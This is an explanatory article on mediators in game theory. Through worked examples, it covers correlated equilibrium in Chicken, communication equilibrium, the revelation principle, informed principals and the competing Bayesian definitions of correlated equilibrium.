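# Mediators and communication equilibria: coordinating players through a trusted party, and replacing that party with protocols or AI

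## What a mediator adds to a game

In game theory, a mediator is a party outside a game that helps the players coordinate. It may first collect private reports from them. It then draws a joint plan at random and tells each player only that player's part. The players are free to ignore the advice, but in many games self-interested players who listen to a mediator all do better than they could by choosing separately. Robert Aumann introduced the basic idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), and economists later extended it to players with private information. Economists and computer scientists have since studied what could replace a mediator when the players don't have one or don't trust one. The candidates are conversation among the players, cryptography, physical devices such as ballot boxes, and software, including AI systems.

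### Games, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game has a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, counting all motives, including a driver's wish not to see the other driver hurt. When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, and the rule may involve a lottery.

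In a Nash equilibrium, players choose their strategies independently, and no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many actions has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomize.

The game of Chicken shows what players can gain under this concept and what gains they still miss. Two drivers, Row and Column, drive towards each other, and each must swerve or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used the following payoffs, with Row's listed first.

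| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses the same structure to describe two countries that dispute a territory and must decide whether to mobilize. War corresponds to the crash.

Both drivers would be content with (6, 6), but it is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to swerve gets 7 by daring. In the two equilibria without randomizing, one driver dares and the other swerves, since swerving gives 2 and daring would give 0. Each is stable once the drivers expect it, but the drivers are identical, so the payoffs give them no way to decide who gets the 7. Thomas Schelling thought people often solve such problems by using some detail of the setting that makes one solution stand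 out. Where no such detail exists, the Academy considers the third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomize, more plausible.

To find it, suppose Column swerves with probability q. Row then expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from swerving and 7q from daring. Row is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which happens when q = 2/3. The same holds for Column. So each driver swerves with probability 2/3, they crash with probability 1/9, and each expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

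### What talk and a coin toss can do

The drivers might try talking first. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. A promise to swerve is of little use here, since a driver who expects the other to swerve would rather dare. Talk can help the drivers settle on one of the unequal equilibria, but Farrell found that in related games even a small conflict of interest keeps talk from coordinating the players completely.

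They could also agree to toss a coin that both can see, with Row daring and Column swerving on heads, and the reverse on tails. The agreement is self-enforcing because the driver who is due to swerve expects the other to dare. Roger Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, works through a version of Chicken with smaller payoffs in which such a toss raises each player's expected payoff from 2.5 to 3. With Aumann's payoffs, the toss gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5, slightly less than independent randomizing does, because it rules out (6, 6) as well as the crash.

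No public lottery over the three Nash equilibria can give both drivers more than 14/3, because their payoffs add up to 9 in each unequal equilibrium and to 28/3 in the mixed one. For both to get more, they must sometimes reach the outcome that pays (6, 6), but either driver would deviate if they knew that outcome was planned.

### Correlated equilibrium

A mediator can pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each driver whether to swerve or dare. If both obey, each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

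Each driver does best to follow the mediator's recommendation if the other does too. A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to swerve, since the mediator never recommends a crash. Daring then brings 7 and swerving 6, so the driver dares. For a driver told to swerve, two of the three equally likely outcomes remain possible, and the other driver dares in one of them. Swerving brings 6 or 2 with equal chances, an average of 4, while daring brings 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so the driver swerves.

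A lottery with this property is a correlated equilibrium: each player, knowing only their own recommendation, does best to follow it provided the others follow theirs. For two players the condition can take the form of an inequality. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to Row and b to Column, and let u(a, b) be Row's payoff. Then for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

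Σ p(a, b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) · u(a′, b),

where the sum runs over Column's actions b. The left side is what Row gets by obeying on the occasions when the advice is a, and the right side is what Row gets on those same occasions by playing a′. (Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing a turns them into the averages of the previous paragraph.) Column's payoffs must satisfy the corresponding condition. These are the obedience inequalities.

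The inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and linear programming can find the best one efficiently. No efficient method is known for finding Nash equilibria in general. Every Nash equilibrium also satisfies the inequalities, as the special case in which one player's recommendation carries no information about the other's. A correlated equilibrium therefore always exists.

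Aumann's 1974 definition put fewer restrictions on what the players learn. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review written for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, retell an example in which a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether A came up, and the other only whether C did. In Chicken, Row could dare on A and Column on C, each swerving otherwise, which would produce the uniform lottery above. The players receive no advice and work out for themselves how to use their signals. The 1987 definition replaces the signals with recommended actions. Aumann showed that a mediator who only recommends actions can sustain any distribution of play that a system of signals can.

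### The best lottery for Chicken

The uniform lottery leaves some slack, since a driver who hears "swerve" strictly prefers to obey. The mediator can use that slack to recommend (6, 6) more often. Let each unequal outcome have probability p and let both drivers swerve with probability 1 − 2p. A driver who hears "swerve" obeys if

6(1 − 2p) + 2p ≥ 7(1 − 2p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is 6 − 3p, so the mediator wants p as small as obedience allows, and the answer is p = 1/4. Giving the crash some probability would only lower the payoffs.

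| Outcome | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Public coin toss | Uniform lottery | Best symmetric lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve (6, 6) | 4/9 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only Row dares (7, 2) | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only Column dares (2, 7) | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Both dare (0, 0) | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff to each | 14/3 | 9/2 | 5 | 21/4 |

A driver who hears "dare" is again certain that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver who hears "swerve" now thinks the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Obeying gives an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring gives 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. The driver is indifferent, and so still has no reason to disobey, but any more probability on (6, 6) would make daring the better choice. For example, with probability 0.6 on (6, 6) and 0.2 on each unequal outcome, a driver who hears "swerve" would expect 5 from obeying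 and 5.25 from daring.

Each driver faced the same two-thirds odds in the mixed Nash equilibrium, with the same payoff of 14/3. The whole gain comes from the recommendation to dare. A driver who dares in the mixed equilibrium risks a crash and averages 14/3, while a driver who dares on the mediator's advice gets 7 for certain. Each driver receives that advice a quarter of the time, which raises the driver's overall expected payoff to 21/4.

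Forges and Ray give the general rule for games of this shape. Let t be the gain from daring instead of swerving when the other driver swerves (here 7 − 6 = 1), and l the loss from crashing instead of swerving when the other driver dares (here 2 − 0 = 2). The best p is t/(l + 2t), as long as the drivers' combined payoff is higher when both swerve than when only one does. A worse crash lets the mediator more often recommend that both drivers swerve, because a driver told to swerve has more to lose by daring if the other driver also dares.

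### Why the advice has to be private

Suppose the mediator read the whole draw aloud. The drivers would still follow it when it selected either of the two unequal outcomes, since each is a Nash equilibrium and neither driver would gain by deviating. They would not follow it when it selected (6, 6), because each driver would know that the other was about to swerve and would dare instead. When the recommendations are private, a driver who hears "swerve" obeys because there is a one-in-three chance that the other has heard "dare".

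Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*. A player can infer everyone else's recommendation from their own if the device is public, but a private device can leave them uncertain. Public devices, such as the coin toss, can produce lotteries over the equilibria the game already had. In Chicken, raising the drivers' average payoff above 14/3 requires keeping each driver partly uncertain about the other's recommendation.

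### The separate jobs of a mediator

So far the mediator has drawn an outcome from an agreed lottery and told each player only their own part of it. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, treat these as separate problems for anyone who wants to do without a trusted party. Public randomness is fairly easy to get, for example from a program on a blockchain. Private delivery tends to require heavy cryptography or additional players who share the work.

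Chicken, as described here, needs nothing more, because both drivers know all the payoffs. Often drivers would not know them all. For example, Row might drive an armoured car and hardly mind a crash, and Column might have no way of knowing this. A player's type is what they know privately before the game, such as their costs or tastes. A game in which types come from a commonly known distribution is a Bayesian game, following the work of John Harsanyi. To fit its advice to the players' types, a mediator has to collect reports of them, so it must give the players a reason to report honestly as well as a reason to follow the advice. Myerson treats correlated equilibrium as the simple case in which each player has only one possible type, so there is nothing to report.

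The mediator's remaining job is to act or to punish, which matters because advice alone is sometimes worthless. In the prisoner's dilemma that Aumann uses, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so a player has no reason to follow a recommendation to cooperate, whatever lottery the mediator uses to choose it. A mediator could change this only if it had some power over what happens, such as making moves for players who delegate them.

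Players who replace a mediator with a protocol they run among themselves also need a way to deter cheating. Usually they can threaten only with how they will play the game, and they may not want to carry out that threat. Suppose Row moves first in Chicken and Column sees the move before choosing. Column announces that it will dare whatever Row does. If Row believes this, Row swerves and gets 2, while Column gets 7. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. Yet if Row did dare, Column would get 0 by keeping the threat and 2 by dropping it, so Column would drop it. Row should therefore dare. The Academy observes that Nash equilibrium tests behaviour only along the path that play actually takes, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Sequential rationality rules out such threats by requiring that a player would want to carry out each planned action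 if the moment for it came.

Some threats pass this test. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, the cryptographers Dodis, Halevi and Rabin have the honest player punish a cheat by holding the cheat to the lowest payoff the honest player can force. When both drivers move at once in Chicken, that payoff is 2, and the honest player forces it by daring. If the cheat responds by swerving, the punisher gets 7 and has no reason to relent. In a game where the punisher would get less by punishing than by forgiving, the same threat would not be credible.

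### What it means to trust the device

Even the two basic jobs require a great deal of trust in the mediator. The players must know the lottery and believe that the mediator draws from it and that nobody else learns their part. A single play gives them almost no way to check. A driver told to swerve cannot know whether the draw was honest or rigged to always let the other driver dare. In both cases, swerving is a best reply.

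Secrecy is just as hard to verify, and one of the players would gain from a breach. Suppose the mediator runs the best lottery for Chicken but secretly shows Row both players' recommendations. Row now dares whenever Column is told to swerve, which happens three times in four, and swerves otherwise. Row's expected payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while Column's falls from 5.25 to 3.25. Discovering the leak would not help Column, who would expect Row to dare after every "swerve" and would still do best to obey.

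## Mediators that collect private information

Suppose Row's car in the game of Chicken may be armoured. Only Row knows whether it is, and Column thinks the chance is one in five. An armoured Row gets 3 from a crash instead of 0, and the other payoffs are unchanged. An armoured Row therefore does better by daring whatever Column does, getting 7 rather than 6 if Column swerves and 3 rather than 2 if Column dares. The lottery that worked best for two ordinary cars no longer works, because an armoured Row would ignore any advice to swerve. The mediator therefore has to ask Row whether the car is armoured, and Row may lie.

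### Communication equilibrium

*Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) describes how such a mediator works. Each player learns their type and privately reports a type to the mediator, truthfully or not. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a lottery that depends on the reports, and privately recommends to each player their own action. Players can follow the recommendation or choose another action. A mediator that asks only for types and replies only with recommended actions is called a canonical mediator.

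The mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium if every player does best to report honestly and obey, provided the others do the same. The concept comes from Myerson's work of 1982 and from Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium*. For two players the condition looks like this. Let s be Row's true type and t Column's, and let q(t | s) be the probability that a Row of type s gives to t. Let μ(a, b | s, t) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to Row and b to Column after the reports s and t. Row's payoff u(a, b, s, t) may depend on both types. Then for every true type s, every report s′ and every function δ that turns a recommended action into an action,

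Σ q(t | s) · μ(a, b | s, t) · u(a, b, s, t) ≥ Σ q(t | s) · μ(a, b | s′, t) · u(δ(a), b, s, t),

where both sums run over t, a and b. Column's payoffs must satisfy the corresponding condition. With more players, b and t stand for the actions and types of everyone else.

The left side is Row's expected payoff from being honest and obedient. The right side is Row's expected payoff from claiming to be type s′ and then playing δ(a) when told a. The inequality tests only obedience when s′ = s, since Row has told the truth, and only honesty when δ(a) = a for every a, since Row then obeys. A rule can pass both tests and still violate the inequality, because a player can gain by lying and then disobeying.

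### Lying and disobeying together

Suppose that when Row reports an ordinary car, the mediator uses the old lottery, in which both drivers swerve with probability 0.5 and each driver dares alone with probability 0.25. If Row reports an armoured car, the mediator tells Row to dare, and tells Column either to swerve, with probability 0.7, or to dare. Column does best to obey. On hearing "dare", Column expects about 5.4 from daring and 5.1 from swerving, and on hearing "swerve", about 4.2 from swerving and 3.8 from daring. A Row with an ordinary car also does best to be honest, expecting 5.25 from the truth and at most 4.9 from claiming armour, but a Row who really has an armoured car poses a problem.

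| What an armoured Row does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports the armour and dares, as advised | 5.8 |
| Reports the armour and swerves | 4.8 |
| Reports an ordinary car and obeys | 5.25 |
| Reports an ordinary car and always dares | 6 |

This driver does worse by only lying or only disobeying, but gains by doing both. An armoured Row will dare in any case, and so cares only about how often Column swerves. Column swerves with probability 0.75 after a report of an ordinary car, but only 0.7 after a report of armour. The mediator can repair the rule by raising 0.7 to 0.75, which gives an honest armoured Row a payoff of 6. The mediator can't raise it further, because an ordinary Row would then claim to have armour too.

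The inequalities are linear in the mediator's probabilities, like the obedience inequalities for correlated equilibrium. Linear programming can therefore find the communication equilibrium that is best for a given player or for any weighted sum of payoffs, as Koessler and Skreta (2026) note in *Informed communication equilibrium*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*. Ten actions allow ten billion functions δ, but a modest number of extra variables can express the same conditions, because a player who has lied can choose the best response to each recommendation separately.

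The inequality also covers a player who in effect opts out by sending the same report whatever their type and ignoring the reply. Vida and Forges deduce that in a two-player game the other player always has a strategy that would leave no type of this player better off than in the communication equilibrium. Players who replace the mediator with a protocol can use this strategy as a threat against cheats.

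### What honesty costs, and why reports have to be private

Giving people a reason to be honest can mean giving up outcomes that everyone would like. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. For simplicity, he assumes that both traders accept any recommended trade that doesn't leave them worse off.

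A seller can gain by lying if the mediator recommends a trade whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, at a price halfway between the two reports. A seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from reporting that value and $45 from claiming $80. The lie loses the sale to a buyer who values the object at $20, but raises the price to a $100 buyer from $50 to $90.

Myerson's repaired plan sets a price of $50 when both traders are eager (the seller values the item at $0 and the buyer at $100). When only one is eager, the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager trader a profit of $20. An eager trader then expects a profit of $33.33 whether they report truthfully or lie, so they have no reason to lie. The drawback is a one-in-twelve chance that the mediator blocks a trade that could have benefited both traders.

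The plan also depends on each trader reporting in private. If an eager seller learned that the buyer had already reported $100, the seller would earn $50 by reporting honestly but 5/6 × $80, or about $67, by claiming a value of $80.

### A messenger who sometimes gets lost

Some of the gains from mediation arise because the mediator passes on less than they hear. In an example from Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991), a sender knows their own type, which is equally likely to be a or b, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses x, y or z. The payoffs (sender's first) are those that *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) reproduces from Myerson's *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994).

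| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type a** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Type b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With no information, the receiver chooses y, which has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 for x or z. The sender's expected payoff is then 1. A receiver who knew the type would choose x for type a and z for type b, but type b would rather claim to be type a, because its payoff would be 1 instead of 0.

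A vaguer message over a reliable channel doesn't help either. Suppose the receiver responded differently to different messages. Type a prefers responses closer to x, so it would send only the messages that led to the closest one. Any other message could then come only from type b, and the receiver would answer it with z, which is type b's worst outcome. Type b would therefore copy type a instead, so the receiver plays y in every equilibrium of one-round talk.

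Now suppose the only channel is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. A sender of type a releases the pigeon, and a sender of type b doesn't. The receiver plays x if the pigeon arrives and y if it doesn't. As Blume, Lai and Lim (2024) explain in *Mediated Talk*, when no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender released one. Type b can therefore stay silent without revealing its type.

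A mediator can replace the pigeon. It recommends x or y with equal probability if the sender reports a, and y if the sender reports b. The sender takes no action and the receiver has no private information, so neither can both lie and disobey. It is therefore enough to check that the sender has no incentive to lie and the receiver has no incentive to disobey.

- A sender of type a gets 1 on average from honesty and 0 from claiming to be b.
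- A sender of type b gets 2 from honesty and 1.5 from claiming to be a.
- A receiver who hears x knows that the type is a, and x is the best reply.
- A receiver who hears y thinks the type is a with probability 1/3. Then y pays 2, z also pays 2 and x pays 1, so the receiver has no reason to disobey.

The sender's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

The same effect appears in other games. Forges had published an example in 1985. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studied a standard model in which a biased expert advises a decision maker. In the version most used in applications, a little noise raises welfare at almost every level of bias, and the right amount does as well as any mediator could. Mitusch and Strausz (2004), however, analysed a principal who needs an agent's information and can't commit in advance to how to use it. They found that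 a mediator helps only when a conflict of interest is possible but not too likely.

Survey researchers have used a similar idea since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed it for sensitive questions, such as those about drug use. The respondent privately rolls a die. On a 1, 2, 3 or 4 they answer yes or no to whether they have the embarrassing trait, and on a 5 or 6 to whether they lack it. If one person in ten has the trait and everyone answers truthfully, a "yes" means only an 18% chance that the respondent has it. The researcher can still estimate how common the trait is from the share of yeses. Respondents may dislike even a small suspicion, so the method works only if they also care somewhat about telling the truth.

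### The revelation principle

The revelation principle implies that no system of communication can achieve anything that a canonical mediator can't, even if players can send each other letters, hire agents, publish hints or lie in ways that everyone expects. If players communicate through any such system and then make a single choice of actions, then for every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, some canonical mediator produces the same outcomes with honest and obedient players.

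The proof, which Myerson's lecture gives in words, consists of building that mediator.

1. Each player privately reports a type.
2. The mediator works out what messages a player of that type would have sent in the original equilibrium, including any lies.
3. It feeds those messages into a simulation of the original system and notes what each player would have heard back.
4. It works out what each player would have done on hearing this, including any disobedience, and privately recommends that action.

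The mediator randomizes with the same probabilities wherever the players or the system would have randomized. So if everyone is honest and obedient, each combination of types leads to the same probability distribution over actions as before.

It remains to show that nobody gains by deviating. Suppose a player of type s reports s′ and then plays δ(a) whenever the mediator recommends a. The player could have achieved the same result in the original game by sending the messages of type s′, working out what type s′ would have done with the reply, and applying δ to that. This plan brought no gain in the original game, because the original strategies formed an equilibrium, so the equivalent deviation brings no gain here. Myerson describes a player who lies to the mediator as lying "to himself", because the mediator is carrying out the player's own best strategy.

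The pigeon gives a small example. If the sender reports a, the mediator simulates releasing the pigeon and tosses a coin to decide whether it arrives. If it arrives, the receiver would have played x, so the mediator recommends x. Otherwise it recommends y. If the sender reports b, the mediator simulates sending no pigeon and recommends y. This is the same mediator as the one described above.

The principle's main use is to set limits on what communication can achieve. In the pigeon game, considering only canonical mediators is enough to find the most that any form of communication can do for the sender. Let α be the probability that the mediator recommends y after a report of a, and β the probability after a report of b. On hearing y, the receiver would switch to z unless 2(α + β) ≥ 3β, so α must be at least β/2. Type a then gets at most 2(1 − α), which is no more than 2 − β. Type b gets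 at most 2β + (1 − β), or 1 + β. These bounds add up to 3, and the types are equally likely, so the sender can't expect more than 1.5. No form of communication can therefore do better for the sender than the simple mediator.

The argument covers games in which players may talk for as long as they like but act only once, at the end. Games in which they act and learn at several points need a more careful argument. Economists have also proposed other ways to extend correlated equilibrium to players with private information.

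### What the principle leaves open

The revelation principle can be used to find the rules a mediator could follow in equilibrium, but not to decide which one the players should adopt. In the pigeon game, the receiver would prefer a different mediator, one that answers a report of a with x two-thirds of the time and y otherwise, and a report of b with y two-thirds of the time and z otherwise. This rule is also a communication equilibrium. It gives the receiver 2.5, the most that any communication equilibrium allows, but gives the sender only 4/3.

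Even after players agree on a mediator, honesty and obedience may be only one of several equilibria. If the sender reports at random, the receiver does best to ignore the advice and play y, and if the receiver always plays y, the sender has no reason to report anything useful. The proof shows that the honest and obedient equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it.

The principle doesn't supply the mediator either, and players must trust this one even more than the mediator in ordinary Chicken, which learned nothing about them. Vida and Forges point out that a canonical mediator learns all the players' private information, whereas a plain conversation would let them keep more of it to themselves. The principle also assumes that there is only one mediator. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) find in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that when several designers compete, each with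 their own mechanism, the standard mechanisms can't reproduce some equilibrium outcomes.

### When an informed player chooses the mediator

Mediators are often chosen by someone with a stake in the outcome. The operator of an online platform, for example, decides how its users can communicate and may know things that they don't. Koessler and Skreta study a game in which one player, the principal, chooses the mediator's rule after learning their own type. The other players see the rule, everyone reports to the mediator, and the game continues as before.

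Myerson showed in 1983 that one can assume every type of principal chooses the same rule, so the choice doesn't reveal the principal's type. The mediator can pass on later whatever the choice would have revealed. The rule must be one that no type would want to replace with another. A principal can always choose a mediator that sends the same messages whatever it is told. The other players can always respond to an unexpected choice by ignoring the mediator, because its advice is not binding.

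Koessler and Skreta prove that these two facts determine whether a communication equilibrium survives. It survives if and only if the others could hold some belief about a principal who departs from it, and then play some equilibrium of the game without communication, such that no type of principal gains by departing.

In the pigeon game, every communication equilibrium passes this test when the sender is the principal. If the sender insists on another mediator, the receiver may conclude that the type is b, ignore the mediator's messages and play z, the worst action for both types. Koessler and Skreta make the same point about peace talks. If war is the worst outcome for every type of principal, and the others would be willing to fight under some belief about the principal, letting the principal choose the mediator does not rule out any communication equilibrium.

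They also construct a game in which the choice eliminates the entire gain from mediation. A principal promotes a new technology to three agents. With probability 3/4, the principal is a type that gets 3 if the first agent adopts it and 0 otherwise. The other type gets 1 if the first agent doesn't adopt it and 0 otherwise. Both types also lose from certain combinations of the three agents' choices, which a mediator can use to punish lies. The first agent wants to adopt only if the probability of the 3-point type is below one half. Without communication, that agent doesn't adopt, and the principal's average payoff is 1/4. The best mediator gives the 3-point type an expected payoff of 1 and the other type 0, for an average of 3/4.

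A principal who already knows their type won't stick to that mediator. If the principal stays silent instead and the first agent adopts, the 3-point type gets 3 instead of 1. If the agent doesn't adopt, the other type gets 1 instead of 0. If the agent adopts with some probability, at least one type still gains. Some type therefore prefers silence however the agents interpret it, and the only payoffs that remain possible are those the principal had without a mediator. A principal who could commit to the mediator before learning their type would have kept the full 3/4.

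The choice matters even without private information. In another of their examples, both players know all the payoffs, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each of them 4. The game also has a correlated equilibrium that gives each of them 3. An outside mediator could sustain it, but a player who controlled the mediator would refuse to, because staying silent guarantees that player a payoff of 4.

All these results assume that the players can communicate only through the mediator the principal picks. Koessler and Skreta think this assumption is reasonable for platforms, organizations and legal mediation, where the principal controls the communication channels.

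## Competing definitions when players have private information

How much a mediator can help depends on where it gets its information. In the pigeon game, the receiver gets 2 without a mediator and at most 2.5 with one that has to ask the sender's type. But a mediator that already knows the type can recommend x for type a and z for type b, and the receiver obeys and gets 3.

One definition of correlated equilibrium is enough when players have no private information. When they do have private information, called their types, there are several definitions, which differ in what the mediator may know and what each player may learn from the advice. Françoise Forges compared five of them in 1993, and other economists have added more.

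### Mediators that hear nothing

A mediator that knows nothing about the players' types can still give each player a strategy that lists an action for every type the player might have. Row's strategy might be "dare if your car is armoured, otherwise swerve". In a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a combination of strategies from a lottery and privately sends each player their own. After reading the whole strategy, each player must have no better option than to follow it. This is Aumann's correlated equilibrium applied to a larger game, in which a whole strategy counts as one action.

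An agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium uses the same kind of lottery, but each player learns only the action for their actual type. The name comes from treating each type of a player as a separate agent with separate advice. The arrangement is odd because the mediator chooses the strategies without knowing the types, yet shows each player only the action for their type. Milchtaich (2014) reports in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* that Myerson found it unnatural. Kevin Cotter, who studied the concept in the 1990s, replied that different types may perceive the same message differently. For example, if a sheet has English and French instructions that don't match, people who read only English will get different advice from people who read only French. The arrangement could also arise if the mediator learns each player's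 type after drawing the strategies but before sending the advice.

An example from Milchtaich shows that the two definitions allow different outcomes. Row and Column each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Row is equally likely to be type + or type −, but the type doesn't affect the payoffs. Column has only one type. The mediator tosses two fair coins, using the first to advise Column and a Row of type +, and the second to advise a Row of type −.

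| | Expected payoff from obeying | Expected payoff from doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **Row, type +** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row, type −** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Column** | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Everyone is willing to obey, so this is an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. In the strategic form, however, Row would see the results of both coins. A Row of type − would then follow the first coin, match Column every time and get a payoff of 1.

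No other lottery over strategies can produce the outcome in equilibrium. A mediator that doesn't know Row's type sends the same messages to both types, so type − can copy whatever type + does. The two types must therefore have equal payoffs in any strategic-form equilibrium. The outcome isn't a communication equilibrium either, because Row would claim to be type + when its type is −.

### Mediators that know the players' types

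In a Bayesian solution, the mediator knows the players' true types or can check their reports. It recommends an action to each player, and the only requirement is that each player does best by obeying. The receiver's payoff of 3 in the pigeon game comes from a Bayesian solution.

The definition doesn't require an actual mediator. Aumann showed in 1987 that rational players who start from the same probabilities will act as in a correlated equilibrium, whatever private information they have (recounted in Forges 2023, *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*). The Bayesian solution extends this result to players with types, who may also have learned something about each other's types from outside the game.

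A mediator that knows the types may reveal them through its advice. In the pigeon game, a receiver who hears "x" can conclude that the sender's type is a. Belief invariance rules this out. As before, let μ(a, b | s, t) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to Row and b to Column when their types are s and t. The mediator's advice to Row is belief-invariant if the sum

Σ μ(a, b | s, t),

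taken over Column's actions b, is the same for every t. The probability that Row hears a may then depend on Row's own type but not on Column's, so hearing a tells Row nothing new about Column's type. The same must hold for the advice to Column. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) shows how close this comes to having no mediator. If the recommendations are also independent of each other once the types are given, all that remains is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game.

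### Forges's mistake

A mediator may need to know the players' types even if its advice to each player reveals nothing about the others' types. In the 1990s, Forges and Cotter both mistakenly took this property of the advice, called belief invariance, to characterize the outcomes that an agent-normal-form mediator, which doesn't know the types, can produce. Forges returned to the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of this mistake.

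Another of Milchtaich's examples, with payoffs added here, shows what goes wrong. Row and Column are each either type + or type −, with all four combinations equally likely. If both are type +, they each get 1 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise. In the other three cases, they each get 1 for choosing different sides and 0 otherwise.

A mediator that knows the types can toss a coin to choose between the two successful pairs of actions, then tell each player their own action. Both players always get 1. The advice is belief-invariant because each player hears "left" or "right" with equal probability whatever the types are.

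A mediator that doesn't know the types has to choose an action for each of the four possible types in advance. Suppose it picks left for both players when they are type +. Each player must then go right when they are type −, to differ from an opponent of type +. But then both go right when both are type −, when they should differ. Every plan fails for at least one of the four combinations of types, so the players can't expect more than 3/4.

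This outcome is also a communication equilibrium, since honest players already get the highest possible payoff. So some communication equilibria are not agent-normal-form equilibria, and the coin example showed that some agent-normal-form equilibria are not communication equilibria.

*Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) gives a condition that belief invariance does not guarantee, called strategy representability. It requires that a single lottery over strategies reproduce the mediator's probabilities for every combination of types. A Bayesian solution is an agent-normal-form equilibrium exactly when it meets this condition.

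### Facts that no player knows

Suppose the sender leaves the pigeon game, so no player knows whether a or b is true when the receiver chooses. a and b are now states of the world, not types. In a Bayesian solution, the mediator knows only the players' types, so the receiver gets 2. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the mediator also knows the state. The only requirement is again that players do best to obey. The receiver's payoff can be anything from 2, when the mediator reveals nothing useful, to 3, when it reveals the state.

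*Information design in multi-stage games* (Makris and Renou, 2018) explains why Bayes correlated equilibrium is useful even without a mediator. Bergemann and Morris proved that a game's Bayes correlated equilibria cover exactly the outcomes that could arise in Nash equilibrium if the players received extra information of any kind. An analyst who doesn't know what the receiver has learned can therefore still conclude that the receiver's expected payoff lies between 2 and 3. Makris and Renou extend the result to games with several stages.

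Forges's fifth version, the universal Bayesian solution, starts from the possible states rather than from player types fixed in advance. It builds up what players believe about the states, each other's actions and each other's beliefs. Any information a mediator might provide can then count as part of a player's type. Forges showed that leaving types open in this way removes the differences between the other definitions.

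### How the definitions fit together

In the table, the last column gives the next larger sets. Every outcome that meets one definition also meets those named there.

| Definition | What the mediator knows | What each player hears | Requirement | Contained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing about types | An action for each of their possible types | Obedience | Agent-normal-form; communication |
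| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing about types when it draws the strategies | The action for their actual type | Obedience | Belief-invariant Bayesian solution |
| Communication equilibrium | Reported types | An action | Honesty and obedience together | Bayesian solution |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | True types | An action that reveals nothing new about others' types | Obedience | Bayesian solution |
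| Bayesian solution | True types | An action | Obedience | Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | True types and the state | An action | Obedience | Universal Bayesian solution |
| Universal Bayesian solution | The state, with types left open | An action | Obedience, given whatever the player knows | (largest set) |

Strategic-form equilibria are the hardest to sustain because players see the most. Each player receives a full strategy, which lists an action for every type the player might have. The player can do anything that a lie to the mediator would make possible by looking up the action for another type. The player can also combine information from the actions listed for several types, while a single lie would reveal only one of them.

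Fujii uses this to construct an outcome that is both a communication equilibrium and an agent-normal-form equilibrium but not a strategic-form one. A player can take a safe payoff of 1/2 or try to earn 1 by matching the other player's action, which is equally likely to be any of four. The advice meant for the player's second type would narrow the four actions to two, and the advice meant for a third type would narrow them to a different pair. A player who lies about their type gets only one of these hints and guesses right half the time, which is no better than the safe payoff, but one who sees the whole strategy has both hints and can match for certain.

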